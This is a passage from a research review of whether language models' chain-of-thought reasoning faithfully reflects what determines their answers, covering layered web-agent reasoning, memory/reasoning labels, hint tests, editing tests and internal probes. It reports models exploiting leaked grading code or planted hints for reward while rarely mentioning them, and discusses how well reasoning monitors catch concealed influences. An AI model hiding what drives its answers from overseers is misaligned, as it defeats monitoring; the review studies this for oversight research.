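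A third possibility, that the reduced agent still wrote an ordinary chain of thought, is more favorable to their claim. The experiment would then compare layered with unlayered reasoning, which is close to the comparison needed to test their claim. But length could still explain the result. The template includes a recap of the task and a summary of the next action, so layered reasoning is probably longer than an ordinary chain of thought. More text gives the model more computation before it clicks, and a recap can help it keep track of the task. An agent could get both benefits without sorting its reasoning by knowledge type.

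The paper reports no test of an agent with equally long but unlayered reasoning, or of one trained on the same sentences with the factual, conceptual and procedural headings assigned at random. Researchers have used this kind of shuffled-label control to test labels that separate memory from reasoning. If the agent with shuffled headings did as well as the original, the benefit would come from the content of the reasoning rather than its classification. Another informative comparison would be with reasoning organized by a different principle, as in *WebCoT*, which trains web agents on reasoning built around reflecting and looking ahead, branching between options, and going back after a mistake.

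It is especially hard to tell how much the conceptual layer contributed. The closest comparison is between the version with factual and procedural training, which completed 23.47% of tasks, and the versions with all three types. But the paper doesn't specify whether the first version wrote layered reasoning. If it didn't, conceptual training added only about 2 points, or four tasks out of 213. If it did, the gain could be about 16 points on the probable set of five sites. Both comparisons test the effect of removing the conceptual training examples. No version keeps the full training and omits only the conceptual part of the written reasoning.

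### Faithfulness and hallucination

Guo and colleagues make their broadest claims for the method on the project's website, where they contrast it with models that produce "opaque or hallucinated justifications" and say that its design ensures "interpretability, traceability, and faithful knowledge alignment". The paper reports no measure of faithfulness and no hallucination rate. Its only evidence on either is a set of examples, such as the base model that kept pressing Amazon's search button.

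The ablation provides a little indirect evidence about faithfulness. If an agent does worse without its written reasoning, its actions must depend on that reasoning in some way. But the success rate would also fall if the actions depended only on the extra computation or only on the final summary.

The closest measurement of hallucination is the score for naming a marked element's role and label, which rose from 53.2 to 91.4. This suggests that the trained agent is much better at recognizing what is on a page, even allowing for the advantage of a familiar format. The training examples also seem to have been fairly accurate. In a double-blind check, people accepted 99.2% of the element labels and 97.5% of the descriptions of how a page changes after a click, so the agent is less likely to have learned many false descriptions from the larger model that wrote them.

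However, the test cannot detect invented elements, because every question marks a real one. Counting invented elements would not have required new browsing, since the agent's successful WebVoyager runs alone contain about 850 steps, each with written reasoning. A program could compare every element named in that reasoning with the accessibility tree for the same page, and do the same for an agent that writes an ordinary chain of thought. People could check a sample of a few hundred statements about what an element does.

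## Does it help to separate recalled knowledge from reasoning?

*Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a shuffled-label control on a simpler scheme than the web agent's. The scheme has memory steps, which state facts, and reasoning steps, which work something out from those facts. The models answered general-knowledge questions without a web page, so the facts had to come from what they had learned in training. A reader therefore has no page to compare a memory step with, as they do for the web agent's factual layer.

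OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Given a question and its correct answer, it wrote a series of steps and marked each as memory or reasoning. For each memory step, it also wrote a factual question, which a second copy of GPT-4o answered. These answers became the text of the memory steps. In one example, the question is whether mixed martial arts comes entirely from the Roman Colosseum games. Three memory steps describe the modern sport, the Roman games and the sport's rules, and two reasoning steps compare them and conclude that the answer is no.

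Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on these examples. Each step starts with a few special tokens that mark it as either "memory" or "reason". The trained model writes these tokens itself, so it selects the kind of step before writing its content.

They tested the models on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 82.3% with the tokens and 63.7% without fine-tuning. An earlier method, which puts special tokens before steps without separating memory from reasoning, reached 78.7%.

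### How much the labels added

As a control, Jin and colleagues shuffled the memory and reason tokens among the training steps. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 73.4% to 66.8% for LLaMA-2-7B. Shuffling changes only which token goes with which step, so better facts or longer text can't explain these drops.

Both models did worse on all three benchmarks, which makes a real effect more likely, but the smaller gap, for LLaMA-3.1-8B, could still be due to chance. If the two versions' answers are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about −1 to 6 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 3 to 10 for LLaMA-2-7B. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

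They also trained models on the same steps with no tokens at all, and reported the results for two of the benchmarks:

| Accuracy (%) | LLaMA-2-7B, CommonsenseQA | LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.3 | 26.2 | 63.5 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no tokens | 68.2 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled tokens | 65.1 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
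| Fine-tuned, correct tokens | 71.1 | 78.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

Roughly four fifths of the total improvement appears before the special tokens are added. Some of it may come from practice with the question format, since LLaMA-2-7B originally scored 26.2% on TruthfulQA, which is close to guessing. Some probably comes from distillation, in which a weaker model improves by imitating a stronger one's output. Here the stronger model also had the right answer when it wrote the steps.

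Jin and colleagues argue that the zero-token comparison is evidence against distillation as the explanation for the gain. The comparison suggests that the tokens add something, but most of the gain remains without them. Jin and colleagues also compared the facts in the training examples with those the model wrote during testing and found less than 10% overlap. The model was therefore not just repeating GPT-4o's facts, though it could still have learned GPT-4o's way of working through a question.

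Unlike the zero-token comparison, the shuffled control may overstate the benefit of correct labels, because wrong labels may themselves lower scores. LLaMA-2-7B scored 3.1 points lower on CommonsenseQA with shuffled tokens than with none.

However, the zero-token comparison doesn't control for the extra computation that more tokens allow. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues measured this effect in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with filler, the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original. Compared with no reasoning, the filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning. A few extra tokens per step should have a smaller effect than whole passages of filler.

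The two comparisons suggest that correct labels add a few percentage points to the LLaMA models' scores. The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B is mixed. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 80.7% with no tokens and between 75.6% and 81.2% with them, depending on how many preceded each step. The headline scores on these two benchmarks use the number of tokens that worked best for each model, which slightly overstates the method's benefit.

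### Where the errors arise

Labels could be useful even without a gain in accuracy if they told a reader where an answer went wrong. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judge whether each step matched its label, and had GPT-4o attribute each wrong answer to memory or reasoning. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Memory labels judged correct | Reason labels judged correct | Errors attributed to memory | Memory steps as a share of all steps |
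|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 94% | 71% | 1.7% | about 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 78% | 21.6% | about 17% |
| TruthfulQA | 89% | 74% | 21.1% | about 33% |

They conclude that the model's main weakness is reasoning, since reasoning errors make up over 75% of its errors on every benchmark. For example, one question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The model recalled accurate facts about revolving doors, but it overlooked the security condition and missed the answer, a bank.

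The conclusion is convincing for StrategyQA but less so for CommonsenseQA, where about five sixths of the steps are reasoning steps. Those steps would account for most of the errors even if both kinds were equally reliable. Each memory step was slightly more likely to contain an error than each reasoning step.

The judge also rejected 22% to 29% of the reason labels, perhaps because reasoning steps often introduce new facts. In the martial arts example, a reasoning step includes the claim that Roman combat was often deadly, which appears in none of the memory steps. A reader who checked only the memory steps for false facts would miss an error in that claim.

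Other studies find more factual errors. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the intermediate facts in Gemini's reasoning, and found that reasoning with hallucinated facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) measures how much of the knowledge in a model's steps is correct (precision) and how much of the necessary knowledge the steps contain (recall). For Llama-3-8B, precision was 98.6% when the final answer was right and 81.1% when it was wrong, while recall was 87.0% and 76.0%, respectively. Low recall makes it harder to diagnose failures from step labels, because when the model omits a necessary fact, there is no incorrect memory step to find and the failure may look like bad reasoning.

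### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gives every chain of thought two scores. For the Knowledge Index, GPT-4o extracts the medical claim from each step and compares it with textbook passages, and the score is the share of steps that agree with them. The other score, Information Gain, measures how much the steps help a second model predict the correct answer. If PPLᵢ is that model's perplexity (roughly, how surprising it finds the correct answer) after step i, and there are t steps, then

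Information Gain = (1/t) Σᵢ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ) = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ)/t.

On medical questions, training Qwen2.5-7B by imitation raised its Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 63.4 but lowered its Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying reasoning to copy, raised both, to 60.2 and 0.42. An accuracy score alone would not show this difference, which matters here because both the layered web agent and the models with memory tokens learned by imitation.

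However, the drop in Information Gain may mean that the trained model is wordier rather than worse at reasoning. The intermediate terms in the formula cancel, leaving the total improvement divided by the number of steps, so splitting the same argument into twice as many steps halves the score. The paper attributes the drop to redundant steps.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) also supports scoring facts separately. GPT-4o-mini rated chains of thought for factuality, coherence, usefulness and "faithfulness", defined as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. The last three ratings correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. Reasoning can evidently read well and still contain false facts. The high correlation between coherence and "faithfulness" also suggests that a judge who only reads the text can't tell the two apart.

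The type of a step can also determine how to check it. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) classifies steps by function, such as fact retrieval or computation, and uses external sources to find factual errors and formal logic to find logical ones. This seems the most practical use of sorting steps by type, and it doesn't require the model to write in layers, because the system classifies the steps afterwards.

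### Factual hints and procedural hints

Researchers can also compare types of knowledge by supplying them to a model. Wu, Sachan and colleagues did this in a pilot for *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026). For each problem, GPT-5.2 wrote one short paragraph of factual knowledge, such as definitions and theorems, and another of procedural knowledge, such as how to break the problem down and check the result. Neither paragraph was supposed to reveal the answer or any intermediate results. Six models then attempted competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming problems with one paragraph or the other.

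| Model | Gain from factual hint (points) | Gain from procedural hint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The "reasoning" versions are models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Procedural hints helped more on average for every model, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, but the overall advantage was small, at about 1.6 points. The largest difference, 16.7 points against 9.6 for the Qwen2.5-7B reasoning model in mathematics, comes from a test with only 30 problems.

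The instructions to GPT-5.2 may also have favored the procedural hints. GPT-5.2 had to write the procedural paragraph as a hint for solving the problem, but the factual paragraph as background that "might be relevant", without stating its connection to the question. A factual paragraph that said which theorem mattered might have helped as much as the procedural one.

An older experiment found the opposite. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024), Li, Lin and colleagues gave 32 models either the facts needed for a question or a step-by-step plan. Facts helped more on 10 of 13 datasets, and plans helped more only on CommonsenseQA and two sets of simple arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to follow a plan for harder problems. The factual hints may also have revealed more than the plans did, since they were meant to include every fact the solution required.

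These results show that both types of knowledge can help, which gives some support to having a factual and a procedural layer. They don't establish that one type is generally more useful. In both experiments, a much stronger model supplied the knowledge, but an agent has to write its own layers and may get them wrong.

### Can people agree on the type of a step?

Even in the hint experiments, the types were hard to separate. Li and colleagues noticed that a list of facts in the right order works partly as a plan, so they added irrelevant facts and scrambled the order. Wu and colleagues call the distinction "functional rather than absolute", because a procedure can include a theorem along with instructions for applying it.

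Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos provide the most encouraging evidence in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026). They had Llama-3.3-70B divide chains of thought, mostly about mathematics, into steps and label each with one of the taxonomy's six mental processes, from "remember" to "create". Two people independently labeled 1,633 of the steps. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

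κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two labelers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.89 between the two people and about 0.91 between the model and each person, which is very high.

However, one of the two people was an author, and the authors had trained the other. Both followed detailed rules, including one that settles many hard cases in advance by giving the highest label to any step that involves several processes. The model had also already cut the steps they labeled, each meant to contain a single process, and deciding where to cut may be the hardest part when a sentence mixes a fact with an inference.

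Agreement was lower in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), where Jeong, Hwang and colleagues sorted mathematical reasoning into eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. Three people labeled each of 84 passages and agreed unanimously on 59.5% of them. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two labelers, was 0.67. GPT-5, which labeled the full dataset, matched the majority label on 76.2%. These labels are accurate enough for studying averages over many steps, but someone looking for the mistake in one chain of thought would often start from a wrong label.

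Neither study examines the distinction between factual and conceptual knowledge, because Zoumpoulidi and colleagues use the taxonomy's mental processes rather than its knowledge types. Their "remember" label includes both recalling a theorem and restating the question, even though the two need different checks.

Whether a statement is factual or conceptual depends on where the agent got the information, which the wording doesn't reveal. Suppose a web agent writes "Element 57 is the maximum-price field." If the accessibility tree names the element "Max price", the agent can copy that information, and the sentence is factual. If the element has no name and the agent infers its purpose from the "Min price" field beside it, the same sentence is conceptual. A reader who finds it in the factual layer would reasonably assume that the page states it, when it may be a guess.

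Jeong and colleagues also found that they could identify a step's type from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This worked almost as well for steps with factual errors as for steps without them, and for recall steps the errors made little difference. The types of step also correlate only weakly with correct answers. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tried to predict which solutions were correct in a set where half were. Using length alone, their predictions were 62.3% accurate, and adding the proportions and order of the mental processes raised this to 63.1%.

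### Why this doesn't test faithfulness

The shuffled-label control tests the causal effect of labels during training. It shows that correct labels helped a model learn to answer questions, but not that the trained model uses a given memory step to reach its answer. GPT-4o had the correct answer before it wrote the examples, so the trained model may have learned to write steps that fit an answer rather than steps that produce it, as with the web agent's browsing sessions.

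Jin and colleagues also show that their model gives the special tokens more attention than ordinary words. Attention weights indicate which earlier tokens a model draws on as it writes, but the researchers acknowledge that using these weights to judge importance is controversial. Even if attention did measure importance, heavy attention to a special token wouldn't show that the fact after it mattered. Information Gain doesn't show this either, because it measures whether the steps would help a different model.

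Gekhman and colleagues come closer to testing faithfulness. They extracted the facts from Gemini's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with its reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, so the recalled facts can influence the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers would need to change one of those facts and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For instance, if a memory step were edited to say that the first laptop was made in the fourth century BC, a model that relied on that step should become more likely to answer that Aristotle used one.

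## Does an ordinary chain of thought show what determined the answer?

Researchers have run many experiments like this on ordinary chains of thought, which models write without prescribed fields. Some researchers add a cue to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Others cut or alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Still others examine and change the numbers the model computes internally. These methods often give conflicting results, largely because they test different things.

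### Planting a cue

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, then switches to A when a researcher asks again with the added sentence "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model's reasoning discusses only the subject matter, it leaves out the hint that changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by an expert, to tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the biasing features. The models seem to have gone from question to answer without relying on the reasoning they wrote.

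Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a fake answer key in the question's metadata and grading code that seemed to have leaked. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

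Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions, since the chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets raised the rate of mentions, measured by faithful@k, to as much as 90% in some settings. If faithful@k follows the usual naming convention, it counts a hint as mentioned when any of k attempts mentions it, so part of the rise comes from making more attempts.

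Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a model followed a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

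For newer models, the best evidence comes from *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Anthropic had written in its reports on several 2025 models that the test no longer worked, because the models had mostly stopped following the hints. Redwood reran it on 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that every one still followed some hints toward wrong answers. The GPT-5.6 models followed hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic provide only a summary of the reasoning, so some of the missing mentions may have been in the original text.

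All 30 models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Young cites a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges hints therefore depends partly on which hints the researcher chooses.

### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment

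The rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), covers 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong. One method searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passes the remaining cases to three language models. Another uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

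| Model | Phrase search and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two methods disagreed most about sycophancy hints, in which a person suggests an answer. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, the first method counted an acknowledgment and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened only twice. If a model mentions a professor's suggested answer, works through the question and reaches the same answer, its text doesn't show whether the hint determined its choice.

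This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1's figure was only 39%. When Claude 3 Opus judged Redwood's transcripts, the result was close to Chen and colleagues' number, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful, and no one knows which judge is right.

Some apparent omissions may also be lucky guesses. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports two runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 198 graduate-level science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a correct hint, a researcher could have credited the hint for all 16 changes and then faulted the reasoning for not mentioning it. Redwood found that the gap between wrong and correct hints shrank from 34 to 19 points once it removed questions that a model sometimes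 answered correctly without a hint.

### Cutting and altering the steps

A more direct test is to change the reasoning itself. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model writes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. If a researcher changes the result of the first step from 9 to 8 and has the model continue from there, a model that relies on this step should answer $16. If it still answers $18, it may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

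Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with a row of periods. The model relied heavily on its reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others. It relied on it most for algebra and logic problems, and least for science questions that it could answer from memory.

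The periods didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered and not just the extra computation, though filler did help somewhat in a later experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Lanham and colleagues reworded the reasoning to test whether its exact phrasing carried hidden information. A paraphrase should have destroyed any such information, but they found no sign that it contributed much to accuracy.

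They also compared models of different sizes. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything will give the same answer whatever a researcher does to its reasoning, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models' reasoning was a less faithful account of how they reached their answers.

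Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured reliance step by step. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and checked how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. That preference, LD, is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, on a scale that makes different models comparable. The measure is

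NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

A value of 100 means that the preference disappeared, and 0 means that the damage had no effect. A negative value means that the model preferred the correct answer more strongly after the damage. They tested three small models on 100 problems per task, including GSM8K and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures:

| Model | NLDD on GSM8K | NLDD on PrOntoQA |
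|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models solved at least 99% of the problems in both sets, so these differences can't be inferred from accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed its PrOntoQA answers and that the written reasoning interfered. The corruption itself may be partly responsible. In their example, it changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added negation could push a model toward "False", the correct answer to their sample puzzle.

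The paper's main claim is that reasoning has a "horizon", 70% to 85% of the way through, after which further steps contribute little. It defines the horizon as the step where corruption does the most damage. But in the results, that step ranges from step 5 of 8 (63%) to step 16 of 16 (100%). For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, it was the last step, so those cases can't show that steps after the horizon contribute little.

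The position is hard to interpret because corrupting step 3 of 8 also removes steps 4 to 8, so the damage can't be attributed to step 3 alone. A small effect is also ambiguous, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because the earlier steps may already have been enough to produce the answer. Replacing one step and keeping the others would be a better test. Until someone does that, the horizon is a weak reason to ignore the end of a chain of thought.

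### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a step's content in the model's hidden states, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from them. In a bracket-matching task, Ye and colleagues could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma solved none of the problems. A model can evidently hold the right information without using it, so finding a stated fact inside the model doesn't show that the fact determined the answer.

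Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, therefore removed information as well as reading it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. They had a model answer each question directly and again after a chain of thought, and kept the questions where the two answers agreed. They then found the features active in both runs at the point of answering and removed them from the direct run. If r is the original hidden state, r′ the state without the shared features, and ŷ the model's answer, the effect is

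Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′).

These are the average drops in probability for three of their five models:

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | OpenbookQA (science facts) | LogiQA (logic) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Removing the features that the two runs shared usually had a much larger effect than removing random features they did not share, so the shared features matter for the answer. However, the number of shared features was a poor predictor of their importance, and some of the important ones matched nothing in the written reasoning.

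Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, but a model could get a high score while ignoring its chain of thought. If it ignored the chain, its hidden state would be almost the same in both runs. The runs would then share nearly all their features, and removing those features would keep the model from producing its answer.

The differences between tasks fit this worry. The scores are highest on easy science questions, where Lanham and colleagues found the least reliance on reasoning, and lowest on arithmetic, where written steps seem most useful. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest NLDD in Ye and colleagues' arithmetic results and the lowest Δp in this table. The models may also give their direct answers to arithmetic problems little probability, so that probability could not fall much. Δp seems to measure whether a model reaches its answer through similar concepts with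 and without reasoning, which doesn't show that the reasoning determined the answer.

### Answers that need written work

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that models can't reach some answers without one. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, though people may not be able to understand it.

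METR tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It gave the models mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as a software developer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how often each model could decipher each clue without writing anything.

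When a clue required written work, the models almost always showed that work. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of deciphering it, and those three may have been labeling errors.

METR's standard was looser than the one in most hint tests. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning passes METR's standard because it includes the whole calculation, even though the model gives a false source for it. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were complex.

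The reasoning was still informative when it failed that stricter standard. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It still detected about 99% when the models could decipher the clue without writing out any reasoning.

These results come from an artificial setting, because METR told the models to use the clues and excluded clues that the models often ignored or couldn't solve reliably. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes a test in which models were free to ignore the hints. The models followed simple hints well above the baseline rate, often without disclosing it, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. This suggests that they weren't secretly working out the harder hints.

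According to the same post, whether a model needs to write out its work depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.5 concealed simple hints most often, although it was only moderately likely to follow them. METR expects that models may eventually stop needing a chain of thought for tasks like the ones it tested. Its experiments date from August 2025, and today's models can probably decipher some of those clues without writing anything.

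### Why the measures disagree

Wang and colleagues compared several measures using Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA. Δp had a correlation of only about 0.10 with tests that cut or alter the text. Its correlation was 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step, and 0.30 with a score for the mismatch between internal computation and written reasoning. A higher mismatch score means less faithful reasoning, so unless Wang and colleagues reversed its sign, that score and Δp tend to give opposite results on faithfulness.

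Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models, using how often each model mentions hints to predict how the two would rank. Most of the measures ranked them as predicted. But one measure of necessity, which blocks the model's attention to its reasoning, ranked them in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant. The test also assumes that mentioning hints is a good standard, which is disputed.

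The measures can also give different results even when each works properly. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for A, and the argument then leads it to answer A. The reasoning would count as unfaithful in a hint test because it doesn't mention the professor, but as faithful in an editing test if damaging the argument changed the answer. Both results would be correct, because the hint shaped the argument and the argument determined the answer.

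This seems to happen often. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that many chains that fail hint tests pass on other measures, more than half in some models. It also finds that hints can change the answer by influencing the reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention them. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the model leaves the hint out because the sentences in a chain of thought mostly help it solve the problem, and naming the hint may not help. The hint still pushes the reasoning toward one answer.

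This also weakens the inference from Turpin and colleagues' experiment. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes their method as holding the reasoning approximately constant while changing the biasing feature. But the reasoning isn't identical, and small differences could lead the model to the biased answer. A better test would take the reasoning a model wrote with the biasing feature present, put it after the same question without that feature, and see whether the model still gives the biased answer.

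The one-sided argument for A is faithful by the definition used here, but a reader can't tell from it that the professor influenced the answer. Hint tests can reveal such omissions, but only for influences that a researcher thought to plant. Editing tests show whether particular sentences matter, but they make a model continue from text it might never have written, so its response may not show how it uses its own reasoning.

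### What a reader can infer from written reasoning

A chain of thought is therefore better evidence that its calculations affected the answer than that nothing else did. If a shopping agent adds shipping costs to a dozen prices and chooses the cheapest laptop, it probably needed the written sums, and an error in one of them would likely explain a wrong choice. If it chooses the first laptop on the page and gives sensible reasons, the laptop's position may have influenced the choice even though the reasons don't mention it.

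Many of a web agent's individual clicks are closer to the second case. Matching a request for a 1 TB disk to a link named "1 TB" takes little computation, so the argument from necessary computation gives little reason to think that the written reasoning, layered or not, determined the click. The argument applies better to plans that combine information from several pages, because the agent may have no other way to keep track of that information.

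## Does a structured chain of thought determine the answer?

To test a chain of thought by editing it, we need to predict how the answer should change. With an ordinary chain of thought, this prediction is often uncertain because the model may restate the edited fact later, correct it, or never need it. Some structured chains of thought remove most of this uncertainty. For example, if a student's grade is the number of checklist items marked True, changing one item from True to False should lower the grade by one.

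Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Breaking the Chain* to test twelve open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model filled in an intermediate structure and then gave an answer, which a fixed rule could also compute from the structure. The researchers then edited the structure, left the task unchanged, and asked for the answer again.

| Dataset | Task | Intermediate structure | Typical edit |
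|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Checklist of 6 to 8 True/False items | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether a claim is supported or refuted | Yes/no answers to 1 to 7 smaller questions | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A formal query to run on the table | Change a column or an operator |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | A line-by-line trace of the variables | Change a variable's value |

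The experimenters put the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to add the answer. They also switched off the separate reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models, so these models could not reason about the edit before answering.

Let mᵢ be the structure a model writes for task i, yᵢ its answer, and f the fixed rule, so that f(mᵢ) is the answer the structure implies. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the model's new answer. The two measures are

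Own consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

Strong consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(mᵢ) = yᵢ and f(mᵢ\*) = yᵢ\*]

where N is the number of tasks and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Own consistency is the share of answers that match the model's own structure. Strong consistency is the share that match both before and after the edit. The paper's main result is the gap between the two.

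### Two chemistry students

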